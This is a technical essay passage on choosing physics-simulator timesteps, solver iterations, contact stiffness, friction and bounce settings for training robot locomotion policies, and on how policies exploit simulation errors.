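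Checking a body's path takes more computation than checking its position, especially if the body is rotating, so path checking makes most sense for small, fast objects. It fixes only missed contacts. The engine still holds the other forces constant during each timestep, and a stiff joint is no more stable than before.

### Testing whether the timestep is small enough

Engineers can test a timestep by replaying a trained policy at half and then a quarter of that timestep and comparing the average returns. The decimation has to double each time, to 8 and then 16 for Asimov, to keep the policy rate the same. Any other setting that the code counts in timesteps also has to double, so a motor delay of two timesteps becomes four and then eight.

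Here are three invented results.

| Policy | Return at 5 ms | Return at 2.5 ms | Return at 1.25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| C | 100 | 55 | 54 |

For policy A, 5 ms is small enough. Policy B loses 10 points and then 5, as expected if the error is proportional to the timestep. If the losses keep halving, the return will level off at about 80. Policy C loses nearly half of its return at once, so it probably relied on something that happens only at 5 ms. The engineer should watch a recording to find out what.

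However, Policy C may be using a physically valid gait rather than an exploit, but with so little stability margin that a slightly different contact makes the robot fall. Training a new policy at 1.25 ms would help distinguish these cases by showing how much return is available without the coarse timestep.

The idea comes from tests of the physics engines themselves. Erez and colleagues simulated several systems with a timestep of 1/64 ms as a reference, then doubled the timestep repeatedly, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference. They measured this only over short stretches because motion with many contacts can be nearly chaotic, so two simulations that differ slightly may drift far apart even if both are accurate. *Exponential Integration for Efficient and Accurate Multi-Body Simulation with Stiff Viscoelastic Contacts* (2021) uses the same reference timestep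 and measures the error over a single control step. Average return is less sensitive to drift, since two runs can differ in every footstep and still cover the same distance.

In robotics tests published in 2015, Erez and colleagues found MuJoCo far more accurate than the other engines at a given speed. They develop MuJoCo, and the engines have changed a lot since then, but a 5 ms timestep may still be much less accurate in one engine than in another.

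Engine tests can't replace the test on a trained policy. The humanoid in the 2015 comparison lay on the floor and wiggled under preset torques, while a trained policy may spend far more of its time in states with large errors.

Some engines also change the contact model when the timestep changes. For example, MuJoCo has a safeguard that softens contacts that are too stiff for the timestep, so a smaller timestep can make them stiffer. The test then measures the combined effect of both changes. A policy that passes can still exploit errors that don't depend on the timestep, such as gliding.

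Kurtz and Castro's integrator runs a similar test continuously. It computes each timestep once in full and again as two halves, then uses the difference to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, the integrator repeats the step with a smaller timestep. For this method, the estimated error grows with the square of the timestep, so the integrator halves the timestep when the error is four times the allowed size. It can take small timesteps when a foot lands and larger ones while the foot is in the air. Most robotics simulators keep a fixed timestep, partly because this makes the amount of computation predictable.

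### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to change only the physics timestep and then measure exploitation or performance on a robot. The closest is a small test in *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewards for smoother humanoid walking. Their smoothness gain in MuJoCo did not carry over to another simulator, IsaacLab, and they suspected the numerical integration. So they retrained in MuJoCo with a timestep of 1/60 second, using three random seeds, and joint acceleration became nearly five times worse. Their explanation is that the finer timesteps had averaged out brief spikes in the contact forces.

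This is a large effect, but it's hard to tell what caused it. Fu and colleagues describe the normal setup as a 15 ms step divided into five substeps, which makes the physics timestep 3 ms, and they say the policy rate stayed the same. But a policy can't act every 15 ms if the new timestep is 1/60 second, or 16.7 ms. If each action lasted for one new timestep, the policy rate fell only from 67 to 60 Hz. If each action still lasted for five, it fell to 12 Hz, which could make the motion jerky by itself.

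The way they measured acceleration may also have contributed, because they calculated it from changes in joint position, and the result can depend on how far apart the samples are. They did not test the retrained policies on a robot or at a finer timestep. The experiment suggests that coarse physics timesteps can make motion much rougher, but it is not evidence that the policies earned reward from the coarse timesteps.

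*ModelicaGym* (2019), an older experiment, has a similar problem. It trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart at five timesteps between 0.01 and 1 second. Training was too slow at the smallest timestep, the agent failed at 0.5 and 1 second, and 0.1 second worked well. But the timestep also seems to have set how often the agent acted, and an agent that acts once a second can't catch a falling pole, however accurate the physics is.

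Without better evidence, engineers choose different timesteps. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026) uses a 4 ms timestep and a 50 Hz policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2, while *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) uses 1 ms and 100 Hz for a robot with 12 actuators. The engines differ, so both choices may be reasonable. MuJoCo's developers say only that each model has a comfortable range of timesteps, below which extra computation doesn't meaningfully improve accuracy. For a particular robot, the replay test is probably the best guide, and it needs no retraining.

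### When a smaller timestep backfires

A smaller timestep can encourage exploitation if the policy acts at every physics timestep. Reducing the timestep from 10 ms to 1 ms lets such a policy change its command 1,000 times a second instead of 100. This can produce artificially fast control signals, as Xu and Tran (2026) note in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. The engine solves its equations more accurately at the smaller timestep, but the policy can send commands whose effects those equations model poorly.

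Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, but real links and gearboxes flex slightly. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) reports that policies learned to exploit this idealisation by changing their commands quickly, which worked very well in simulation but made the real robot oscillate. A smaller timestep would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have solved the same rigid equations more accurately.

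Gangapurwala and colleagues trained policies at rates from 5 to 200 Hz, all with a 2.5 ms physics timestep. On the real ANYmal C, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate, while the policies at 25 Hz and below did not. Because the timestep was the same, a change in integration accuracy can't have caused the vibration. The remedy is to raise the decimation, as in the replay test.

In many simulators, the PD controller updates its torque at every physics timestep. If the real controller runs at 400 Hz, a 1 ms timestep makes the simulated one 2.5 times as fast, and the policy may come to rely on corrections that the real motors make too late. Holding each simulated torque for 2.5 ms would prevent this. But shortening the timestep would then no longer make the torque update more often, so a light joint with high gains can still become unstable, as it might on the real robot.

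## More solver iterations

Raising the number of solver iterations refines the simulation, as shortening the timestep does. How much it helps depends on the robot and the solver. A four-legged robot on flat ground may need only a few iterations, while an animatronic figure with closed linkages can need a hundred.

### What the solver has to find

At each timestep, the engine computes how every contact point would move without contact forces. Where two surfaces would move into each other, the solver finds a force that stops them. The normal force, the part perpendicular to the surface, can push but not pull, and it must be zero if the surfaces separate. Friction can't exceed the friction coefficient times the normal force. The surfaces stick while friction is below that limit and slide when it reaches the limit, with friction opposing the sliding.

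A single contact is easy to solve, but contacts affect each other. Suppose a robot stands on a loose box. The foot presses the box into the floor, so the floor has to push harder, which presses the box up against the foot. The solver has to find a pair of forces that satisfies both contacts at once.

Projected Gauss-Seidel approaches the answer one contact at a time. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, describe a version with these steps:

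1. Compute the velocity at the contact, using the current forces at all contacts.
2. Change the normal force to reduce the approach speed. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
3. Recompute the velocity and change the friction force to reduce sliding. If the result exceeds the friction limit, cut it to the limit.
4. Go to the next contact, using the new forces.

One solver iteration is one sweep through all the contacts. "Projected" means that the solver brings forces back into the permitted range, and "Gauss-Seidel" means that it uses each new force immediately.

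### A two-contact example

Take two contacts with normal forces f₁ and f₂ and no friction. The surfaces stop approaching each other when

2f₁ − a·f₂ = 2 − a

2f₂ − a·f₁ = 2 − a

The 2 on the left measures how strongly a force separates its own contact, and the coefficient a measures how strongly it presses the other contact together. The right-hand side is the approach speed that the forces must cancel. The units are chosen so that the answer is always f₁ = f₂ = 1.

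With a = 1 and both forces starting at zero, the first sweep gives f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The second gives 0.875 and 0.9375. Neither force ever goes negative, so the example can leave out the rule against pulling.

Updating f₁ reduces its error to a/2 times the error in f₂. Updating f₂ then reduces its error to a/2 times the new error in f₁, so a full sweep multiplies the error in f₂ by (a/2)².

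| Sweeps | Error left in f₂, a = 1 | Error left in f₂, a = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 81% |
| 2 | 6% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 12% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 1.5% |

With a = 1.8, four sweeps give forces of 0.52 and 0.57, little more than half the force each contact needs. The problem is symmetrical, but the forces differ because the solver updates f₂ last. A policy could conceivably use such an imbalance to turn or drift.

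Starting from zero is a harsh test because engines usually start from the previous timestep's forces, which is called warm starting. With warm starting, a robot that stands still gets accurate forces after a few timesteps. A foot that has just landed has no previous force to start from, so the errors are probably largest during impacts and rapid shaking, such as the jitter that early Open Ant policies learned.

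### How other solvers differ

Sweeps are awkward for graphics processors (GPUs) because each update depends on the one before it. Some GPU engines instead update every contact at once from the old forces. In the two-contact example, this multiplies the error by a/2 per pass, so it takes twice as many passes as sweeping to reach the same accuracy.

PhysX, the engine in Isaac Gym, has a solver variant called temporal Gauss-Seidel. Abuelsamen explains that it builds substepping into the solver iterations. Each iteration advances the bodies by a fraction of the timestep, so the next can correct errors at their new positions. PhysX also has separate counts for position and velocity iterations, so a paper that gives one number for "solver iterations" leaves the setting unclear.

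MuJoCo's default solver uses Newton's method, which handles all the contacts together. It searches for the joint accelerations that minimise a function, which increases as the motion departs from what it would be without contacts and as it violates the contact constraints. In each iteration, the solver approximates this function by a quadratic and solves a set of linear equations to find the quadratic's minimum. One iteration would solve the two equations above whether a is 1 or 1.8.

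Real problems take more steps because the objective function changes shape whenever a contact opens, closes or starts to slide. A full step may then overshoot, so the solver runs a line search, which tries different step lengths in the same direction to find one that gives a low objective value. MuJoCo sets a separate limit on line-search iterations. If that limit is too low, a Newton iteration can stop at a poor point, which later iterations then have to correct.

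Iteration counts aren't comparable across solvers. Projected Gauss-Seidel at a = 1.8 would leave 12% of the error after ten iterations, the setting for Menlo's Asimov. Newton's method usually converges in a few iterations, though each takes more computation.

Stopping early is also riskier with some solvers. After every sweep, projected Gauss-Seidel produces contact forces that don't pull and that stay within friction limits, even when they are far from correct. Beker and colleagues note that Newton methods that solve directly for the forces can violate these constraints before they converge. A simulated foot that could briefly pull on the floor would give a policy grip that the real robot lacks. MuJoCo's Newton solver avoids this problem because it solves for accelerations instead.

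### Robots that need many iterations

Heavy parts resting on light ones are a hard case. Put a box of mass M on a box of mass m and treat each pair of touching surfaces as one contact. A force from the floor moves only the lower box, while a force between the boxes moves both, so the matrix is

[[1/m, −1/m], [−1/m, 1/m + 1/M]]

Each sweep multiplies the error by the product of the off-diagonal entries divided by the product of the diagonal entries. This factor is (a/2)² when the off-diagonal entries are both a and the diagonal entries are both 2. For the two boxes it is M/(M + m), where M is the mass of the upper box and m is the mass of the lower one. Setting a = 1.8 gives a factor of 0.81, which corresponds to an upper box about 4.3 times as heavy as the lower one.

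| Upper box | Lower box | Error left after one sweep | Sweeps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 100 kg | 1% | 1 |
| 1 kg | 1 kg | 50% | 1 |
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 99% | 70 |
| 1,000 kg | 1 g | 99.9999% | about 700,000 |

Experiments support this estimate. In the tests in *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), solvers that work contact by contact could not solve the last pair. *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) tested XPBD, which sweeps through the constraints similarly but corrects positions directly, by dropping one box onto another, with masses of 1 and 100 kg. The error remained significant even with 200 iterations per timestep, where the default is 2. By the formula above, 200 sweeps would leave 14% of the error with the heavy box on top.

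Linkages that form closed loops are also difficult. MuJoCo represents a robot as a tree of joints that can't separate, but a loop doesn't fit in a tree, so the engine has to cut it at one joint and have the solver hold the cut ends together. Tsounis and colleagues, who built Kamino for robots with such linkages, report that projected Gauss-Seidel often lets these joints drift or behave like springs. One of their test models, an Iron Man figure, has 13 loops and moving parts that weigh from 12 g to 49 kg. XPBD needed 100 iterations per 0.2 ms timestep to keep the figure's motors from seeming springy.

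Many-finger grasps are hard to simulate because the contacts last a long time and stay close to slipping, the object is usually much lighter than the hand, and many different sets of finger forces can produce the same motion. In another test in *Contact Models in Robotics*, contact-by-contact solvers produced internal forces that stretched a stationary cube. These forces cancel out, so they don't move the object, but they could mislead a policy that uses simulated contact forces as an input or in its reward.

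Walking is less sensitive to the choice of contact model or solver. Abuelsamen points to a four-legged robot in the same comparison whose speed on flat ground hardly changed with either. Differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain.

### What a policy can exploit, and what iterations can't fix

If the solver stops when the support forces are only half as large as they should be, a foot starts to sink into the floor. Loops in the legs can open slightly and close again, like springs that the real robot doesn't have, and a policy might learn to bounce on them. Objects can creep through a hand's grip because the finger forces are still too small to hold them.

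Extra iterations help with all these symptoms if the solver hasn't converged, but the contact model can also cause them. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers. Some contact models, including MuJoCo's, soften contacts to make the equations easier to solve. In these models, friction can't hold an object completely still against gravity, so the pen slips slowly however hard the fingers squeeze, even if the solver converges perfectly.

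Gliding, the slight hovering of sliding objects, also comes from the contact model. In the model's basic form, the gap equals the timestep times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 5 ms timestep and a friction coefficient of 0.6, a foot sliding at 0.2 m/s would hover 0.6 mm above the floor. More iterations only bring the solver's result closer to this gap.

Some engines also limit friction separately along two perpendicular axes. If each component can reach the full limit, the combined force along the diagonal can be 41% too large. A policy that learned to push off diagonally would gain grip from this error at any iteration count.

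Tsounis and colleagues' test of a box on a flat floor shows both kinds of error. Raising XPBD from 2 to 20 iterations made the box's path accurate, but it still started to slide slightly too early. In MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo, the box wobbled as it slid, as if the floor were uneven. They attribute the wobble to a term missing from the contact model, which extra iterations can't supply.

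### Substeps instead of iterations

An engineer can use a fixed amount of computing time for more iterations or for smaller timesteps. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compared running n iterations in one timestep with splitting the timestep into n substeps and running one iteration in each. Substepping was much more accurate and took a similar amount of computing time.

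This works because the distance gravity moves a body from rest in one step grows with the square of the step's length. In a 5 ms step, the body moves about 0.25 mm, which the solver has to correct if the body is resting on the floor. In a 1 ms step, the body moves only about 0.01 mm. A single solver pass may be inaccurate, but it has only one twenty-fifth as much movement to correct.

The team hung a heavy weight from a chain of rigid bodies, with a mass ratio of 1,000 to 1.

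| Method | Time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 100 iterations | 4 ms | joints visibly separated |
| 1 step, 500 iterations | 17 ms | chain still visibly stretched |
| 100 substeps, 1 iteration each | 6 ms | chain stiff and stable |

In a contact test with a heavy box resting on a stack of capsules, the stack collapsed with 100 iterations but stayed up with 100 substeps. Substeps were not enough for a chain of particles about 20 cm long with a mass ratio of 100,000 to 1. The maximum error fell from 322 m with 100 iterations to 3.2 m with 100 substeps, which is still too large for the result to be useful.

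In these tests, which come from computer graphics, Macklin and colleagues detected collisions only once per frame and reused the contact list in every substep. This saves a lot of computation but can miss contacts that a shorter physics timestep would detect. Substepping also improves damping forces less than positions, because velocity errors shrink only in proportion to the step length.

Substeps can also make overlapping bodies separate faster. If the solver removes a 1 mm overlap in one 5 ms step, the bodies separate at 0.2 m/s, but in a 1 ms substep they separate at 1 m/s, so a policy would gain more from stamping. Macklin and colleagues prevent this by capping the separation speed.

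Later results suggest that substeps don't always replace iterations. With XPBD, the Iron Man figure needed both a very short timestep and 100 iterations, although Tsounis and colleagues didn't test whether one iteration with even shorter steps would have worked. MuJoCo's Newton solver probably gains less from replacing iterations with substeps because it already needs few iterations.

### Replacing iteration with a formula

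*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that doesn't iterate. It predicts how each contact would move without contact forces, then computes a force as if the contact were a spring and damper. The force depends on the predicted overlap and approach speed, and is zero if the formula would make it pull the bodies together. The engine applies this rule along several sliding directions to produce friction. Because each contact has its own formula, a graphics processor can compute all the forces at once.

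This avoids stopping too early, but the forces no longer adjust to one another within a timestep. If a contact carries a load from elsewhere in a stack, its force may be too weak at first. The overlap then grows over the next few timesteps until the spring pushes hard enough.

Borse and colleagues dropped 125 small objects in a pile and measured how far they sank into each other, using a 2 ms timestep. The mean depth was 1.7 mm in MuJoCo Warp. In ComFree-Sim it ranged from 3.9 mm with the softest of six settings to 0.9 mm with the stiffest. They write that greater stiffness increases the depth, which contradicts these measurements. MuJoCo Warp's contacts are soft by design and engineers can change their stiffness, so the 1.7 mm depth doesn't mean that it needed more iterations.

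In a separate test with 512 parallel environments, ComFree-Sim ran about three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp, and its computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of contacts. It was nearly twice as fast when simulating a hand holding a cube. However, the threefold speedup came from the softest setting, which allowed more than twice MuJoCo Warp's penetration depth in the pile test. Stiffer settings don't add arithmetic, so they may be just as fast per timestep. But they could require smaller timesteps, and Borse and colleagues note that their engine already tends to benefit from smaller timesteps than MuJoCo Warp.

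The ComFree-Sim paper tests the engine for planning, not for training policies. On a real robot hand, a planner using ComFree-Sim had an average success rate at turning objects 27 percentage points higher than one using MuJoCo Warp. It also computed each plan about 2.4 times as fast, so it could respond sooner. These results don't show that ComFree-Sim is safe for reinforcement learning. The planner looks only 0.19 seconds ahead and then starts again from the object's measured position, so simulation errors have little time to build up. But a policy in training can encounter the same error millions of times and learn to depend on it.

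### Iteration count and exploitation

None of these studies trains policies at several iteration counts and compares them in a reference simulation, so they don't show how much exploitation extra iterations remove. Tsounis and colleagues come closest, having trained a policy in Kamino for BDX, a two-legged robot without closed linkages. The policy performed about as well as controllers trained in PhysX. This result fits the evidence that solvers matter little for simple walking, but the comparison is between entire engines, and they don't report an exploitation gap.

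The replay test for timesteps works here too, with the timestep fixed and the number of iterations doubled, then quadrupled. With projected Gauss-Seidel at a = 1.8, going from 10 iterations to 20 and then 40 would cut the remaining force error from 12% to 1.5% and then 0.02%, so the return should soon settle. If the return keeps changing, the robot probably has large mass ratios or closed linkages, and a different solver may help more than extra iterations. If the return doesn't change at all, the solver may have been stopping before it reached the iteration limit, as some do once the error is small enough.

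## Stiffer and more pessimistic contact parameters

If a simulated floor is too springy or has too much grip, engineers can make the contact parameters stiffer or more pessimistic. Smaller timesteps and more iterations can't correct these errors.

Stiffer contact brings the simulated ground closer to a rigid floor, so the policy gains less from sinking into it. This corrects the simulation if the real ground is harder than the simulated one, but it can introduce a new error if the robot has soft rubber feet. Pessimistic settings include lower ground friction, no bounce and extra joint friction.

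| Parameter | Where engineers set it | What a conservative value takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness and damping | *solref* and *solimp* in MuJoCo | ground that cushions a landing |
| Friction coefficient | surface properties in both MuJoCo and PhysX | grip for braking, turning and climbing |
| Restitution (bounce) | *solref* in MuJoCo; surface properties and a speed threshold in PhysX | height gained from rebounds |
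| Contact margin | *margin* and *gap* in MuJoCo; *contactOffset* and *restOffset* in PhysX | forces that act before surfaces touch |
| Push-apart speed | a cap in several engines | launches from overlapping bodies |

### Contact stiffness in MuJoCo

MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the manual's chapter on building models, describes each contact as a spring and damper. Engineers usually set a time constant T, which controls how quickly the contact corrects an overlap, and a damping ratio ζ. A third number, the impedance d, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly the contact can resist. If d is constant, a foot's vertical motion during contact follows

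a + (2/T)·v + r/(T²ζ²) = (1 − d)·a₀

Here r is the foot's height above the floor (negative when they overlap), v its velocity, a its acceleration, and a₀ the acceleration it would have without the contact force. *solref* sets T and ζ (20 ms and 1 by default). *solimp* sets the impedance, which by default rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap.

For a body at rest, v and a are zero, so it sinks by (1 − d)·g·T²·ζ². With the default *solref* and d = 0.9, that is 0.39 mm. This depth doesn't depend on mass, although a heavier robot would sink deeper into a real rubber mat.

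Landings produce much deeper overlaps. With ζ = 1, a foot that lands at speed V sinks by about V·T/2.72 and decelerates at up to 2V/T. The table uses a landing speed of 1 m/s and leaves out any distance the foot travels before the engine detects the contact.

| Time constant | Depth at rest | Depth on landing | Peak deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 1.6 mm | 14.7 mm | 50 m/s² |
| 20 ms | 0.39 mm | 7.4 mm | 100 m/s² |
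| 10 ms | 0.10 mm | 3.7 mm | 200 m/s² |
| 4 ms | 0.02 mm | 1.5 mm | 500 m/s² |

With a long time constant, a robot can stamp its feet and produce only a mild impact in simulation. If the reward penalises hard impacts, the penalty for stamping is then too small. Raising the impedance from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut how far the feet sink into the ground at rest tenfold but hardly change the landing, so removing the cushioning requires a shorter time constant.

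Stiffness also matters more than damping in ComFree-Sim, the engine that computes contact forces without iterating. When Borse and colleagues dropped a pile of small objects in the simulator, raising the stiffness setting fivefold cut the mean overlap from 3.9 to 1.0 mm, while raising damping fivefold cut it by at most 0.2 mm. Their planner for the real robot hand used the lowest of those stiffness values, so a planner can work on hardware without very stiff contact.

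Measuring stiffness may also be better than raising it. The MuJoCo developers argue that materials differ, so a soft contact model needs enough parameters for engineers to fit it to each system. Modelling a soft foot as rigid to be safe introduces an error in contact stiffness, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* warns that even small errors in stiffness or friction can change the ground forces and the timing of a gait enough to destabilise a policy that otherwise works.

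### Contact that is too stiff for the timestep

The timestep limits how stiff a contact can be. MuJoCo's developers recommend a time constant of at least twice the timestep, and by default the engine raises any smaller value to that minimum, according to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*. At a 5 ms timestep, an engineer who requests a 4 ms time constant therefore gets 10 ms, and would need a timestep of 2 ms or less to get 4 ms.

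Suppose a foot is descending at 1 m/s and the engine first detects it 2.5 mm below the floor's surface. The timestep is 5 ms and the damping ratio is 1. The table shows the results of the equation above with the safeguard turned off and gravity ignored.

| Time constant | Deepest overlap | Speed at which the foot leaves the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 5.8 mm | 0.11 m/s |
| 10 ms | 2.5 mm | 0.13 m/s |
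| 5 ms | 2.5 mm | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.5 ms | 2.5 mm | 5 m/s |

In the last two rows, the foot leaves faster than it arrived. The engine holds the large upward acceleration constant for the full 5 ms, so it keeps pushing long after the foot should have stopped. At a time constant of 2.5 ms, the foot leaves with 25 times the kinetic energy it landed with. In this example, the foot gains energy when the time constant is below about 6 ms, so MuJoCo's 10 ms minimum leaves some margin. A policy trained without that minimum could learn to use the extra energy to hop, which would be a worse exploit than the cushioning the engineer wanted to remove.

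Softer contact tolerates a longer timestep. The developers recommend experimenting with both settings together when a model is hard to simulate.

MuJoCo also accepts stiffness and damping directly, as negative numbers in *solref*. With a damping ratio of 1, a 10 ms time constant corresponds to a stiffness of 10,000 and a damping of 200. An engineer who uses this form with a 5 ms timestep should treat those values as the limit.

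### Ground friction

On level ground, the floor supports a robot's weight, m·g, so friction can push the robot horizontally with a force of at most μ·m·g, where μ is the friction coefficient. The robot can therefore accelerate horizontally at up to μ·g without slipping. A running robot can briefly press down harder than its weight, but it presses less at other times, so the limit still holds on average over a stride.

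Suppose the real floor offers a coefficient of 0.8 and the engineer trains with 0.4.

| | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest horizontal acceleration | 7.8 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Shortest stopping distance from 2 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.51 m |
| Tightest turning radius at 2 m/s | 0.51 m | 1.02 m |

The policy learns to use only half the braking and turning force that the real floor can supply, but the floor can then lose half its grip, perhaps to dust or water, before the gait starts to slip.

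When two surfaces in MuJoCo have different friction coefficients, the engine uses the larger one unless one surface has a higher priority. If the floor has a coefficient of 0.8, lowering the feet to 0.4 leaves the contact at 0.8. The engineer has to lower both coefficients or give the feet priority. For stiffness, MuJoCo averages the two surfaces' time constants under the default weights, so feet with a 10 ms time constant on a 20 ms floor produce a 15 ms contact.

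A wide range of friction values may not be pessimistic either. *SKooP* trained a legged robot in Isaac Gym with friction coefficients from 1.0 to 3.0, then tested the policy in MuJoCo at the edges of its training ranges. The robot followed forward and sideways speed commands about as well as before, but followed turning commands less accurately. The lowest friction coefficient in training was well above the 0.6 that Lupu and colleagues measured on their floor, so the result is encouraging for floors with plenty of grip but doesn't show how well the policy would work on a slippery one. The test also changed the physics engine, so friction may not be the reason the robot turned less accurately.

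Engineers can also mistake the slow slip caused by MuJoCo's soft contacts for low friction. With the default settings, a firmly gripped object slides down at about a centimetre per second. Raising the friction coefficient is the wrong remedy because it would also let the policy carry heavier objects or brake harder. Raising the *impratio* setting instead makes friction forces stiffer relative to normal forces, which reduces the slip without changing the coefficient. This works well only with elliptic friction cones, which represent the friction limit more accurately than the default pyramidal cones. An extra solver called *noslip* can stop the slip, but MuJoCo's developers call it an ad hoc mechanism and have seen it cause instability when several contacts interact.

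### Bounce, margins and push-apart speed

Restitution is the fraction of its landing speed that a body keeps when it rebounds. A ball with a restitution of 0.5 rises to a quarter of the height it fell from. MuJoCo has no restitution setting, so the bounce depends on the damping. If the contact can push but not pull, the equation gives a restitution of about 0.05 at a damping ratio of 2, 0.14 at the default ratio of 1, 0.30 at 0.5, and 0.57 at 0.2. Setting the damping to zero produces an almost perfect bounce.

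The Newton engine can run MuJoCo's solver, but it converts the settings first. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, if a surface's stiffness or damping is zero or negative, the solver uses a time constant of 20 ms and a damping ratio of 1. An engineer who sets the damping to zero to test a bouncy floor would get MuJoCo's default contact instead, and might wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't depend on bounce.

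PhysX lets contacts bounce only above a certain approach speed, which NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration*, a page of the Isaac Lab documentation, lists as *bounce_threshold_velocity*. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, a foot landing at 0.3 m/s would not bounce, but one landing at 1 m/s still could. To rule out bouncing in hard landings, engineers have to set the restitution to zero. According to the same page, an optional stabilisation pass corrupts contact-force sensor readings, so engineers should leave it off if the policy or the reward uses them.

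The two engines use contact margins differently. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, PhysX starts to generate contact points when two shapes are closer than the sum of their contact offsets. The shapes still come to rest at a distance set by their rest offsets, according to PhysX documentation quoted in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*. With rest offsets of zero, early detection therefore doesn't hold the robot above the floor.

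In MuJoCo, a contact margin can produce force before the surfaces touch. With a 1 mm margin, no gap and the default stiffness, a body would rest about 0.6 mm above the floor. A policy could then push off with a foot that hasn't landed. If the gap equals the margin, MuJoCo still detects the contact early but applies no force until the surfaces meet.

Unity's *Rigidbody.maxDepenetrationVelocity* recommends capping the speed at which the engine pushes bodies apart if they should separate more smoothly than they do by default. For a policy that stamps its feet, the cap limits the gain from each stamp. A body that leaves the floor at 1 m/s rises 5 cm, and one that leaves at 0.5 m/s rises 1.3 cm. Engineers should check what a value of zero does in their engine, because it removes the cap in the settings that Epic Games documents for the Unreal Engine.

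In MuJoCo, stiffer contact pushes overlapping bodies apart faster. A body that starts at rest with a 5 mm overlap leaves at about 0.09 m/s with a contact time constant of 20 ms, and at about 0.18 m/s with a stiffer setting of 10 ms. Stiffer contact usually keeps overlaps shallower, but it will push the robot away faster if an episode starts with a foot in the floor.

### Joint friction on a six-legged robot

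Engineers often raise joint friction for the same reason, although it is not a contact parameter. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on joint friction. "Static friction" here means resistance in the robot's joints, not grip between its feet and the ground. The experiment used Lenovo's Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot with waterproof seals in its motors.

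The team moved the motors back and forth without a load and fitted the inertia, damping and friction to the measured motion. The motor that bends the lower leg had 0.44 N·m of friction, about nine times that of the four-legged Unitree Go1. Removing the seals cut the friction by 70%.

This is still only about 1% of the motor's maximum torque, but commands too small to overcome it don't move the joint. With a stiffness gain of 80, as on ANYmal C, the joint would stay still until its target was more than 0.3° away.

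Hu and colleagues compared three ways of training the robot.

| Joint model in training | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| No static friction | walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
| Neural network fitted to motor data | walked forwards unsteadily on flat ground, failed on stairs |
| Static friction from 0 to 1.2 times the measured value | walked steadily on flat ground and climbed stairs |

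The difference between the first and third rows is strong evidence that the missing friction mattered on this robot, although the team reports no success rates or trial counts. The neural network was at a disadvantage because its data came only from walking backwards on flat ground.

When the simulator used the measured friction directly, the robot stayed still throughout training, probably because friction absorbed the small random movements through which a policy starts learning to walk. Adding friction gradually to a policy that could already walk produced severe jitter on the real robot. Varying the friction widely across simulated robots, so that some had almost none, worked.

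That range is not very pessimistic. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, five sixths of them were below the real friction. The experiment therefore supports including joint friction that the simulator had left out, but it provides little evidence about exaggerating it. But in another simulator, Webots, the policy trained without static friction performed best, while the one trained with it jittered and jumped, though it could still climb stairs.

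*Too Much of a Good Thing* describes another way to avoid the training problem. A team at the robotics company Apptronik first trained a walking policy for its Apollo humanoid in a simple simulation without joint friction, delays, or torque and speed limits. It then trained a second policy in a realistic MuJoCo model, rewarding it for reproducing the first policy's motion. The second policy ran on the real robot without further training. Hu and colleagues failed when they added friction to a finished policy, so copying the motion may work better than adapting the network. But the Apptronik paper doesn't compare its method with training directly in the realistic model.

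Engineers can also fit the friction to data from the robot by matching distributions, as Miller and colleagues did for Spot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) used this approach to compare three adjustments to a simulated Unitree Go2: fixed parameters such as joint friction, learned corrections to the policy's actions, and learned corrections to the motor torques. The torque corrections led to the best retrained policy. With less than five minutes of data from the real robot, they substantially reduced its drift. This suggests that even a carefully chosen single friction value misses part of how real motors behave.

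Values from one robot can also be badly wrong for another. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fitted joint damping of around 5 N·m·s/rad for ANYmal, about 70 times what Hu and colleagues found for Saturn Lite's lower-leg motor. Copying a value that was cautious for another robot could easily make the simulator too optimistic.

### When pessimism helps the policy

Joint friction resists movement, so it also helps a joint hold still. Saturn Lite's joint friction of 0.44 N·m could hold a 0.45 kg weight 10 cm out from the joint without any motor torque. Tripling the friction in simulation to be safe would raise that to 1.35 kg. A reward that penalises torque would then favour policies that rely on this extra support, and on the real robot the limb would sag. High joint friction can also hide vibration, as artificial damping does.

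Removing bounce from simulated contacts reduces the height of a hopping gait, but it also makes landings easier, because a foot that hits the floor hard stays there instead of rebounding. A policy may then learn to drop its weight onto a leg that would bounce off a real floor.

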